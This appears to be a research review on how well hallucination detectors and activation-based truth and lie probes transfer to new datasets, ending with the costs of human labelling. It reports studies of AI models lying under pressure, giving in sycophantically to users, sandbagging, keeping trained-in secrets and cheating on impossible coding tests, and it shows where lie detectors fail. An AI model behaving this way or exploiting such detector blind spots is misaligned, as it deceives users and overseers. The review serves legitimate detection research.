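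People found errors in 86% of Llama-2 7B's descriptions of structured data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The structured data also has a distinctive format, which a simple probe recognized from the model's activations with an AUROC of 1.0. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing the format, without checking the answer.

Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every description written from structured data and nothing else. It scored 0.71 on Llama-2 7B's answers, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP. The paper's precision and recall figures imply the answer counts in this table. Errors were somewhat rarer in this test set than in the whole dataset.

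| Kind of answer | With errors | Without errors | AUROC of the rule | AUROC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from structured data | 123 | 27 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Answers to questions | 52 | 98 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All 450 together | 226 | 224 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The rule flags 123 of the 226 answers with errors (54%) and correctly passes 197 of the 224 without (88%), for an average of 0.71. Within any one kind of answer it scores 0.5, because it gives every answer of that kind the same label.

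In 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the two answers are of different kinds. The table implies that ReDeEP ranked about 80% of these mixed pairs correctly, barely more than the rule's 79%. When both answers were of the same kind, it ranked 55% of pairs correctly.

The pattern was similar for other models. The rule scored 0.81 on Llama-2 13B's answers and 0.73 on Llama-3 8B's, while the same version of ReDeEP scored 0.82 and 0.75. SAPLMA did slightly worse than the rule on all three models. The problem does not come from the RAGTruth paper, which reported results for each task separately.

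Activations seem to contain some information about errors. For Llama-2 7B, a linear probe scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each of the three kinds of answer, higher than ReDeEP every time. But for Llama-3 8B, the same type of probe scored 0.88 on questions and about 0.5 on the other two kinds.

### The same detectors on SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested whether detectors built on RAGTruth worked on SQuAD, whose questions about Wikipedia passages resemble RAGTruth's question-answering task. On SQuAD, a linear probe scored 0.69 when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. Another type of classifier scored 0.66 and 0.50. The linear probe also scored 0.51 when trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering examples, so the structured data in RAGTruth can't have been the only problem.

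SAPLMA kept a little of its ability, scoring 0.55. ReDeEP also came close to guessing, at 0.52, but the paper reports the same score for ReDeEP's ordinary test on SQuAD, so changing datasets may not have caused the failure. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings chosen for that dataset and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

These results may exaggerate how badly the probes transferred. People labelled RAGTruth's answers, but Llama-3 70B labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers, so the definition of an error changed along with the text. The simple probes' AUROCs also mostly match their average recall over true and false answers, which happens when researchers calculate AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. In that case, a probe whose threshold didn't suit SQuAD would have an AUROC near 0.5, the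 level of chance, even if it still tended to give false answers higher scores than true ones.

### Seven detectors on six kinds of text

Huang and Lane tested seven detectors on SHAM-Bench, their pool of six human-labelled datasets. Two of them, LettuceDetect and a Llama-2 13B model that quotes unsupported passages, were trained on RAGTruth. The table compares their F1 scores for marking the right words with that of GPT-5-mini, which was given only instructions.

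| Kind of text | LettuceDetect | RAGTruth model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a supplied text | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.528 |
| Summaries | 0.541 | 0.469 | 0.495 |
| Translations | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.435 |
| Answers to open questions | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.402 |
| Biographies | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.525 |
| *Average* | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.498 |

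The three averages are close, but GPT-5-mini's scores stay between 0.40 and 0.60, while the trained detectors do very well on the first kind of text and poorly on the last. The first two rows come entirely from RAGTruth, so they show how the trained detectors perform on the kind of data they were trained on.

Changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the genre. The RAGTruth model scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries, but 0.323 and 0.357 on summaries from two other datasets. Its training summaries had few errors, and it still flagged few words in the other datasets, where errors were much more common.

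PsiloQA, another trained detector, had the opposite problem and flagged far too much. Errors appeared in 96% of its training examples. On biographies, it found 99% of the hallucinated words, but its precision was only 0.24.

The scoring method probably exaggerates how much worse the trained detectors do on biographies. Huang and Lane average the F1 scores of individual answers, and an answer without errors appears to score 1 if the detector flags nothing. In RAGTruth as a whole, about 71% of the answers to questions have no errors. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score about 0.71 on questions like these, but close to 0 on the biographies, because almost all of them contain errors.

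Comparing detectors on the same text avoids this problem, and GPT-5-mini's lead on biographies is too large to be due to chance, even with only 152 of them. However, ChatGPT wrote all 152, so they are weak evidence about how detectors perform on biographies by newer models. The original dataset supplied no evidence for checking the biographies, so GPT-5 found it. Detectors trained to compare an answer with one relevant document may perform poorly on whatever a search returns.

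Some trained classifiers did well on biographies. MiniCheck, which was trained on synthetic examples and classifies whole sentences, scored 0.777 on them, close to GPT-5-mini's 0.784. It scored only 0.466 on RAGTruth's questions.

Prompted models can also become too specialized. Huang and Lane used an automatic method to improve GPT-5-mini's instructions, with five examples from each dataset and task. Its score on answers based on a supplied text rose from 0.603 to 0.636, but its score on biographies fell from 0.525 to 0.476.

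### A detector trained on varied long answers

The most encouraging transfer results come from the detector that Obeso and colleagues built to flag false names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes. They trained probes mostly on long answers to prompts on many subjects, taken from LongFact and from LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large. For most of LongFact++, a language model listed 1,000 narrow topics in law, medicine, science, history and other fields, and wrote 20 questions about each. They added about 1,000 requests for research references, 500 prompts for biographies and 500 about court cases.

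Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the answers, using web search to check each detail. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct details.

The table shows AUROC on answers by Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for a stronger version of the probe, trained along with a small set of weights added to the model.

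| Test | In the training data? | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | Yes | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | Yes | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | No | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| MATH, worked solutions | No | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact. HealthBench tests new prompts more than a new subject, because LongFact++ has many medical questions. Claude also labelled both sets, so the probes could have scored higher by learning Claude's mistakes. Details that Claude could not verify counted as hallucinations, so a probe might score well partly by recognizing details that are hard to look up.

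MATH is a stronger test because its labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A solution's score was the highest score of any word or symbol in it, so long solutions tend to be flagged more often, and hard problems may produce longer solutions. But two simple uncertainty measures also used the highest score and reached only 0.78 and 0.69, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on MATH (0.852 versus 0.845).

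Obeso and colleagues also compared training on short answers with training on long ones. When tested on TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA. But when tested on long answers, probes trained on TriviaQA remained about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. This is a problem because so many detectors are trained on trivia questions.

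Even the stronger probe found only about 70% of the false details in long answers when it was set to flag 10% of the correct ones. In a SimpleQA trial, the researchers made Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 28% to 50%, but the share attempted fell from 76% to 19%, so the model lost more than half of its correct answers. The method can also miss false statements about real things, such as a claim that a real scientist won a prize that went to someone else.

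### What else carries over

Detectors trained on some sets of short factual questions work nearly as well on others. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained four detectors on three question-answering datasets and tested them on a fourth, repeating this for each dataset. Average AUROC was 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points lower than when the detectors were trained on the dataset being tested. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* used the same design with more varied datasets. The F1 of one detector, SAPLMA, averaged over true and false answers, was 73.9% on TriviaQA but 56.2% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

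Detectors usually lose more accuracy when the subject changes more. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that read selected neurons in five models. Their average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on others. Classifiers trained to recognize errors in judging whether code was secure scored 0.507 on other subjects. For some pairs of subjects, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that signs of error in one subject were signs of a correct answer in the other. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, developed a probe that reached an F1 of 0.82 on HaluEval but did not transfer well between HaluEval, TruthfulQA and ReFact, a set of longer texts with hidden false facts. Training on two of the datasets in turn sometimes reduced the drop in performance.

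Two studies of transfer between language models got different results because their detectors used different models' activations. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on one model, then had that same model read another model's answers. The probe's score usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on one model's activations and applied them directly to another's, where the same numbers can represent different things. Those classifiers scored 0.47 to 0.52, while semantic entropy, which needed no training, scored about 0.75 in the same comparison.

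A detector can score low on a new kind of text because that text is hard for every detector, not because the detector transferred badly. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets and four models, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. They trained the methods that need training separately on each dataset, so the scores don't involve transfer. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.93 on tasks in which the model calls software tools, 0.81 on question answering and 0.67 on news summaries. No method scored above 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models. A detector trained on question answering that scores 0.62 on summaries may therefore do only slightly worse than one trained on summaries.

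The weakest results in that study may look better than they should. None of the more than 500 scores in its main comparison is below 0.5, although many are very close to it. Detectors that do no better than chance should score below 0.5 about half the time, so the researchers may have reversed the scores of detectors that ranked answers backwards.

### Checks that expose false generality

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a linear probe and with simple rules based on features of the dataset. A useful set of rules would cover the type of task, the length of the answer, how well known its subject is and the model that wrote it. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.712 on RAGTruth's questions, but was no better than guessing on the other two tasks.

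A detector's score can depend as much on which model wrote the text as on the type of task. Rathmayr and colleagues had a separate model read answers by all six of RAGTruth's models, then trained a probe on that model's activations. The probe scored 0.86 to 0.88 on descriptions written from structured data, depending on which model read them. The two GPT models made errors in fewer than 30% of these descriptions, while each of the other four made errors in more than 80%. At those rates, simply flagging every description by those four would score about 0.82.

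That rule would score 0.69 on questions, well below the probe's 0.86 to 0.87, and 0.68 on summaries, well below the probe's 0.77 to 0.84. The probe therefore probably detects errors, and leaving one of the models out of its training lowered its score by only about 0.02. But its score on structured data is weak evidence of this until someone calculates it for one model at a time. Scoring each combination of task and model separately would remove both shortcuts.

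A transfer test should also fix everything, including the threshold and the choice of layer, using only the original dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues apply this rule even to methods that need no training, because ReDeEP's settings alone tied it to one dataset. The new dataset's labels should come from people or from a model that did not help label the training data. Researchers should also report how well the detector does when trained on the new dataset, so that readers can tell a failure to transfer from a difficult task.

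A detector with high AUROC and recall can still give mostly false alarms where errors are rare. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 errors. The detector caught all 20, which is good evidence that training on planted errors can help a detector find natural ones, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector gave about 250 false alarms, and only 7% of its warnings were correct.

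Dubanowska and colleagues also suggest asking detectors to mark the wrong words, a test that is harder to pass by a shortcut. A detector that had only learned to recognize structured data could flag the restaurant description, but it could not identify the free Wi-Fi as the error.

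## Do lie detectors and internal signals of truth carry over to new kinds of falsehood?

Some researchers think a model's activations contain a "truth direction", a single pattern that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. If it exists, one probe could do more than flag hallucinations. It could also check statements that nobody can look up and reveal when a model says something it represents as false. Probes trained on simple facts often work on new subjects, but they miss some kinds of lie almost completely.

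### Finding a truth direction

A truth probe usually reads the activations at one layer of the model, at the end of each statement, and gives the statement a score:

score = θ · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, θ is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The most common method, logistic regression, chooses the weights that minimize

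average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A true statement that scores 3 has a loss of only 0.05, but a false statement with the same score has a loss of 3.05, so the weights shift to lower its score. The last term discourages large weights, which would fit the quirks of the training examples, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. The final weights, θ, are the truth direction.

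The early training data were narrow. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used six sets of statements from earlier work, covering cities, chemical symbols, Spanish translations, classes of animal, inventors and general facts. Most of these sets repeat one sentence pattern, such as saying that a city is in a particular country.

On the animal statements, all four types of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random numbers in place of the model's weights. The probes were therefore finding something the model had learned, though perhaps only which words tend to occur together.

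### The word "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two early methods of reading beliefs from activations and found that both failed in basic ways. Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30B, according to their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Adding negations lowered the accuracy of one kind of probe by roughly 20%, according to a review in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). A probe that had only learned to associate "Paris" with "France" would fail in this way, because it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

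Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models use two directions. One separates true from false in every sentence, and the other also separates them but reverses when the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two. Their classifier accounts for both and reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

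Bao and colleagues argue that the problem comes more from weak models than from the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard because 0.5 is chance level. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B.

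With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", multiple-choice questions, TriviaQA and questions about supplied passages. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. They were less effective at filtering out the model's wrong answers. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of all the model's answers were correct, compared with 64.1% of those the probe accepted. These figures imply that the probe accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones.

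The probes also seemed to transfer to news summaries, but they could have done well partly by telling human writing from machine writing. The true summaries came with the BBC collection, while the false ones were machine-written summaries from the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues.

Bao and colleagues also warn that their probes may detect whether a statement is widely accepted rather than whether it is true. Telling which would mean testing the probes on statements such as popular myths, which are widely accepted but false, because what people accept about simple topics like cities and elements is usually true.

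### Different tasks, different directions

Azizian and colleagues at Apple reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They used seven datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA, SQuAD, a set of biology questions and two sets of arithmetic problems. A model answered the questions and an LLM judge marked the answers. They then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test recall of facts. Transfer was poor between most other datasets, and the biology and arithmetic probes transferred least. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, but results were similar for two other small models.

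To explain this, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions scored above 0.7. The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title overstates how different the directions are. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 activations would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so two tasks with a similarity of 0.3 would have a good deal in common. Similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

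In another comparison, the researchers used a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so that each probe relies on few activations. Most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of the activations they used. But when several activations carry the same information, this penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can use different activations to read the same signal.

The best evidence against a universal direction came from training a probe on six datasets and testing it on the seventh. On every dataset, this probe did substantially worse than one trained on that dataset. The best combination of the other six directions also did worse, and a more complex detector made of 16 small networks did no better than a simple probe.

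This could make a probe less useful on unfamiliar questions. In one test, the goal was to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With an ordinary threshold, the probe accepted 34% of them on average and recognized 52% of the correct answers. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but it recognized only 24% of the correct ones.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Bao and colleagues mostly tested whether a probe did better than chance, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether it matched a probe trained for the task. Bao and colleagues also trained their probes on simple statements, many of which the model could recognize as true or false. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, and a model that gets a sum wrong may have no internal record of the error. Their probes may have picked up signs of uncertainty instead, which could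 differ between arithmetic and trivia.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile such results by proposing that models have some truth directions that work for many kinds of statement, some that work for only one, and others in between.

The researchers assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions (a triangle has three sides), facts about the world, logic, fiction (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethics. They then added two kinds of lie.

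The first was sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B answered science questions, then answered them again for a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, as it did on 8.5% of questions, the researchers labelled the new answer a lie. In the honest examples, the user favoured the answer the model had already given.

In the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled the true ones as lies.

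| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | New examples of the same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Lies under reversed expectations | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Lies under reversed expectations | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
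| Everything together | Each kind | About as high as the best single probe |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth generally worked on the other four. They also worked on some earlier tests of deception, such as one in which a model hides insider trading from its boss.

An AUROC of 0.28 is worse than guessing, because the probe gave the false statement a higher suspicion score than the true one in only 28% of pairs. Its scores did track truth, but in the wrong direction, so reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.72. The training data labelled every true statement as a lie, so the probe learned to give true statements higher suspicion scores.

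The exact scores suggest that the probes rely on more than literal truth. If they relied on literal truth alone, the probe trained under reversed expectations would have scored close to 0 on ordinary statements, and ordinary probes would have scored close to 0 on the reversed set. If ordinary probes responded only to whether the model met the user's expectations, they would have scored close to 1 on the reversed set. They scored 0.55, which is consistent with a mixture of the two, or with neither.

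It is also debatable whether these reversed cases are lies. In MASK, the honesty test described earlier, Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes. By that definition, a model that says Paris is in France is not lying, even if the user asked for a falsehood, and a truth probe that does not flag the statement is arguably working correctly.

The failure on sycophancy is harder to explain away, because the model had given a different answer when nobody was pressing it. Chatbot training may be partly responsible. In Llama models, probes built on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before that training. Afterwards, they scored 0.62 with the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 with the 8-billion-parameter one. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only with a stronger penalty on large weights.

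### One signal or a well-fitted mixture?

A probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them, but this doesn't show that the model has a single general representation of truth. Suppose the truth of geographical statements shows up in one activation and honesty towards a flattered user in another. A probe that adds the two activations could detect both, even though they have nothing in common. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations at each layer, so a probe could combine many unrelated signals in this way.

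The researchers also searched for general directions by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction from the activations, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating this. The first five directions all had high accuracy across the different kinds of falsehood. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on insider trading. Once the researchers had removed all the shared directions, the remaining ones worked on a single kind and were close to chance on the rest.

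This is good evidence that some directions are specific to one kind of truth, but each general direction could still be a sum of specific ones. The researchers suggest that this could explain why steering with the shared direction made a model less truthful, as described earlier.

They also found a measure of similarity between probes that explains 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more, and is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of the two probes already separates those statements almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely match it must do so too, which makes the 98% less surprising. The measure corrects a flaw in ordinary cosine similarity, but it doesn't explain why some kinds of truth share a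 direction.

For someone monitoring a model, a well-fitted mixture may be good enough if it covers every kind of lie the model tells. The difference matters for kinds of lie missing from the training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* recommends training on data as varied as possible, but warns that new forms of deception may still go undetected.

### Tests of lying

MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure. Its 1,500 situations are of six kinds:

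- questions about well-known facts
- questions about facts that only the model's instructions reveal
- requests to confirm an earlier falsehood
- requests for made-up statistics
- unfinished drafts that contain falsehoods
- requests for disinformation

The benchmark counts only false statements, so misleading by omission does not count as lying. Ten prominent models from early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of situations. Testing a model only once per situation understates the risk that it will lie. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of situations when tested once, and at least once in 63.0% of them when tested ten times.

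Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, tests the detectors instead. It collects lies and honest replies from open models. Some of the models lie because of a prompt and others because the researchers trained them to. One model, for example, learned to treat the user as male but deny knowing the user's gender. Existing detectors consistently failed on some kinds of lie, especially those that cannot be identified from the conversation alone (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

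Goyal and colleagues trained their own probes on the Liars' Bench data, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For kinds of lie included in the training data, access to one layer of activations was crucial, and further layers added little. For other kinds, larger probes helped, but extra layers did not always do so.

Research on lying is starting to concentrate on a few datasets, as research on hallucination has. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors and competed on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. Other recent studies take their scenarios from MASK or their questions from TriviaQA.

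### Lies that detectors have not seen

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether more realistic training data would help. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models lied in their own words. Some settings came from MASK. In others, models gave in to a user's opinion, hid the real reason for an answer, or sandbagged (deliberately performed below their ability). The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on half the kinds of lie to answer whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half.

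On the kinds of falsehood used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. Combining more datasets did not help. Transfer depended on how similar the settings looked. Training on cases in which a model denied having a skill helped detect deliberate mistakes at chess, but training on factual lies did not help detect falsehoods in role-play.

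A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no extra training. Models were also better at judging a transcript as an outside observer than at answering "Did you lie?" about themselves. But in some settings the model had explicit instructions to lie, which make the lie easy to detect for any judge that can see them.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies that researchers had trained into them. For the prompted lies, they used TriviaQA questions that a model could answer correctly when nothing in the prompt encouraged lying. For the trained lies, they built 13 models with secrets, such as always doing badly at maths in English or inventing citations about AI safety.

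The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Signal used | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
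| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC held up better than its balanced accuracy. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but the researchers had set its alarm threshold using ordinary chatbot replies, and that threshold no longer suited the trained models.

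Training caused only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave models the secret about the user's gender through a prompt instead, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so this kind of lie was hard for them to detect even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the lie into the model weakened this probe.

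When models were prompted to lie, all of these detectors worked better on the more capable ones, in tests of 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Nobody has shown that this also holds for models trained to lie.

Small technical details can change a reported detection rate. The original work on the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues corrected a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

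Lie detectors can learn shortcuts, as hallucination detectors do. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested sandbagging detectors that read a model's text. The detectors had learned to recognize which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the honest and dishonest texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when the same model wrote both.

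A detector that recognized every false statement would still miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false.

### What does the model believe?

Every test of lying needs examples in which a model says something it believes is false, but it is hard to be sure that an example qualifies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have examples they can label with confidence.

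A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her, just as a stick insect fools predators without planning to. It may even have learned that a different answer is correct when Alice asks.

Role-play causes similar doubts. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure site under the White House, and the president asks whether it has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about the agent's posture and calm expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, its answer was often AI safety researchers. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid obviously fictional settings, and they have some evidence that their labels are meaningful. When they asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answers agreed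 with the labels in 83.6% of cases.

Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. MASK assumes that the belief a model states when asked neutrally stays the same under pressure. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was another model, Qwen, it kept saying it was Qwen under normal questioning. By contrast, it readily dropped its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. If a prompt has changed a model's belief, the model is being honest when it contradicts its earlier answer.

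These doubts affect which cases are labelled as lies. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies using simple signs, such as whether a model changed its answer to agree with the user. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were probably random changes of answer. GPT-5's labels are not fully reliable either, since it agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy cases compared but on only six of ten cases involving games.

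Cooney and colleagues point out that building a test for lie detectors is circular, because a researcher must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which already requires a way of detecting lies. They used models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. An LLM judge that read this reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, well above the other detectors, but choosing examples this way favoured the judge.

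They also tested whether the secret beliefs affected other tasks. One model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, their models acted on the belief about gender in 60% to 78% of cases, compared with 49% for the Liars' Bench model that treats users as male.

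Most earlier models trained to lie had less support of this kind, so a detector may have failed on them because there was no lie to detect. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. In a post about *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues report that the ordinary version of this model falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17% to 27% of questions.

Some researchers test lie detectors on lies they did not have to create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that give false answers about censored subjects. Asking the same model to classify its own answer worked well, and probes were a faster alternative that needed less computation.

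*ALEval* uses a model's actions as evidence of what the model knows. It gives the model coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, then asks the model whether it cheated. If the model passed the tests, it must have cheated, so "no" is a false answer. That answer is a lie only if the model recognizes what it did as cheating, and its actions alone may not show whether it does.

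## What does it cost to build an independent human-labelled test?

Labelling 200 long answers for a new test that shares no questions, answers or labels with the standard datasets can cost as little as $1,000. If the labellers are doctors who have to read hospital records, it can cost over $15,000. Labelling with language models costs far less, and a few hundred human labels can correct the average of many thousands of machine labels, though not each individual label.

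### Published prices

Published prices cover very different tasks. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to label the FActScore biographies. This came to $4 per biography, so labelling the 6,500 texts in their larger automated comparison by hand would have cost $26,000. The hourly pay implies that each biography took 10 to 16 minutes, or very roughly 130 to 210 claims an hour. Giving each worker three biographies of the same person, one from each system, saved some time.

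*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster speed of about 350 claims an hour. Its dataset contains short answers to factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. One person would have needed about 100 hours to label all 34,145 claims, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled all of them for about $50 in total. Labelling may be slower in other projects, because each question in *MUCH* came with a Wikipedia page containing the answer and the claims were very short. A simple program cut the answers at punctuation and common words, producing "claims" that averaged under five words or word fragments.

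Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, paid $535 for GPT-4o to mark the wrong words in PsiloQA, a set of about 70,000 answers in 14 languages, or less than a cent per answer. They estimate that human labelling of the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000, or 51 cents per answer. RAGTruth's annotators earned $25 an hour, and two of them labelled each answer.

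The $3,000 figure is probably too low. It would pay for 120 hours of work on 5,934 answers, each labelled twice. That leaves an annotator 36 seconds each time to read an answer, compare it with a passage of about 200 words and mark the errors. This seems fast, even if annotators read each passage once and then labelled all six models' answers to it.

Machine labels can also be expensive when each claim needs its own search. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on grading 400 long answers, or $2.60 per answer, about two-thirds of what Min and colleagues paid people. Song and colleagues also found that SAFE's steps for rewriting claims and checking their relevance took 35 minutes per 100 claims when run one at a time. These are 2024 figures for older models.

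### Why specialist work costs more

Doctors' pay varies widely. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, paid general practitioners in the United States $130 an hour and fact-checkers there $30. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) paid doctors about $14 to $19. *BanTMedQA* (2026) paid physicians in Bangladesh 300 to 600 taka an hour (roughly $2.50 to $5), on average more than the entry-level government rate. Hiring abroad helps only if the doctors know the language and the medical practice that the test covers.

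Specialist work also takes longer. For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3* (2023), three specialist freelancers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of 150 items, for a total of just over $3,700, or about $25 per item for three opinions.

Labellers spend much of their time reading the source. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts spent 30 hours each comparing 100 doctor-written summaries with hospital notes, plus 6 hours settling their differences. Another 100 summaries, written by language models, took each expert 20 hours, because they covered only 20 patients and so there were fewer notes to read.

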